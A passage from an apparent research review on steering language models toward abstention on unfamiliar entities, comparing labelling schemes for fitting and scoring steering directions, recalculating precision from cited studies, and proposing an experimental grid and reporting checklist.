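Ferrando and colleagues found different latents when they compared right and wrong answers instead of known and unknown entities. They used Gemma 2B, an older chat model, and excluded refusals. They chose the latent whose average activation differed most reliably between right and wrong answers across entity types, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 73.2%. In ordinary text, this latent was active on passages about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

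This doesn't show that the label alone produced a different latent. Their entity latents came from a different model, Gemma 2 2B, and from the last token of the name, while the latent for wrong answers came from a token after the whole question. They also chose the entity latents by how often those latents were active, but chose the latent for wrong answers by how strongly it was active. They found similar latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, but the differences in token and method remained. They used these latents to predict errors, not to steer.

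Brzezinka's two directions for Gemma-4, one fitted to familiarity and the other to refusals, have very different effects. But he took them from different layers and different groups of athletes, so the label may not be the only cause of the difference.

The closest study to a direct test is *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026). Sadeghi and Becker steered three chat models on 4,000 PopQA questions and reported results separately for several kinds of question. Each model first gave one greedy answer and five sampled answers to each question, with "I don't know" allowed. When none of the six answers was correct, a wrong greedy answer counted as an uncertain error if it appeared in at most two of the five samples, and as a confident error if it appeared in at least four.

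They then steered each model toward "unknown" at a strength that changed its predictions on unrelated text by a fixed amount. The table shows how many percentage points abstention rose. The last row is recalculated with the two kinds of error pooled.

| Unsteered answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | +7 | +3 | +1 |
| Uncertain error | +44 | +30 | +18 |
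| Confident error | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Either kind of error | +21 | +20 | +8 |

Steering makes Llama abstain on another 44% of unknown questions if only uncertain errors count as unknown, but on another 21% if confident errors count too. Both labels come from the model's own answers, and the steered responses are the same under either label.

According to the paper's counts, the abstentions that steering added for Gemma include about 59 uncertain errors, 12 confident errors and 5 correct answers. If both kinds of error count as unknown, the estimated precision of these abstentions is 71 / 76, or 93%. A label based on familiarity might treat many confident errors as known. If it treated all of them as known, precision would be 59 / 76, or 78%. These figures leave out a few smaller categories of question.

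Sadeghi and Becker used only one label to fit the steering direction. They counted a question as unknown if none of the six answers was correct, whether the model answered wrongly or abstained. Abstentions made up 68–92% of the unknown group in the three models. The direction therefore mainly separates questions that the model already declines from questions it answers correctly. They didn't fit a direction to wrong answers alone, so they couldn't tell whether the high share of abstentions made steering less effective on confident errors.

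Their random directions also raised abstention on uncertain errors, by 7 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 1 in Gemma. Almost any disturbance can apparently turn some uncertain answers into abstentions, so part of the gain is unrelated to the label.

A training study suggests that the fitting label may matter less than expected. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) trained six models to abstain, using either labels for correct answers or the model's own confidence. When the models answered the same share of questions, the study detected no difference in hallucination rates between the two methods. But training can change a model in many more ways than adding one direction can, and failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there is none. Even after training on confidence, the models gave wrong answers that the confidence signal didn't flag on 36% of all questions.

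### A grid of fitting and scoring labels

No published study appears to fit one steering method under several of these labels and score each version under all of them. A researcher could do this with one model and a pool of entities, each labeled in all four ways. The pool would need invented entities and real ones at every level of popularity.

| Fitting label | Unknown examples | Known examples |
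|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Real entities with few page views | Real entities with many page views |
| Accuracy | Real entities the model gets wrong | Real entities the model gets right |
| Pre-answer probe | Real entities with low familiarity scores | Real entities with high familiarity scores |
| Invention | Invented entities | Real entities at all levels of popularity |

The researcher would use the same formula, layer, tokens and number of examples to get a direction from each row. Keeping the formula the same is important because Sadeghi and Becker found that two directions calculated from the same labels could differ in their effects. In Llama, the direction better suited to probing raised abstention on uncertain errors by 32 points, compared with 44 for the other.

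The researcher would then use each direction to steer the model on the same held-out entities. The steering strength for each direction would be set to produce the same abstention rate on a separate set of real entities that the model can't answer questions about. Otherwise, stronger steering could be mistaken for a better label. Running the model without steering, and with a random direction, would show how many abstentions would have happened anyway.

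Scoring each of the four steered runs under all four labels gives 16 pairs of precision and collateral refusal rates. The same responses can be reused for each label because the scoring labels don't affect them. Comparisons between directions are fair when they use the same scoring label, because the arithmetic described above can change a direction's scores from one label to another.

If the direction fitted to invented names scored well under the invention label but poorly under the accuracy label, it would probably be tracking how names look. If all four directions scored about the same under the accuracy label, researchers could fit directions with whichever label is easiest to obtain. Fitting a direction with a probe's labels and scoring it with the same probe would be partly circular, so the score would mainly show how much circularity inflates the result.

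The test would need many entities on which the labels disagree, such as obscure musicians the model can describe and popular ones it can't. Otherwise, all four scoring labels would give nearly the same result. It would also need enough known entities to measure rare refusals. As a rule of thumb, if a model refuses none of n entities, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore requires about 300 known entities, compared with the 55 in Galeone and colleagues' test.

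### What a paper should report

Most of the recalculations in this section were possible only because a few papers gave counts or enough detail to recover them. A paper on steering and abstention should report:

1. The fitting label and the scoring label, with the exact rule for each, the version of the model that supplied any answers, and how the rule treats refusals.
2. The number of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions in each labeled group, both with and without steering. Readers can then calculate precision for any mix of entities.
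3. Separate results for famous, obscure and invented entities, and for each type of entity, such as people and cities.
4. How many entities the researchers discarded, and how often the steered model abstained on them.
5. An estimate of how many "known" labels are wrong, for example from asking the unsteered model new questions about a sample of those entities.
6. How the researchers identified abstentions, and how well that method agreed with human readers on steered responses in particular.
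7. The steering strength, how the researchers chose it, and the results at several other strengths.
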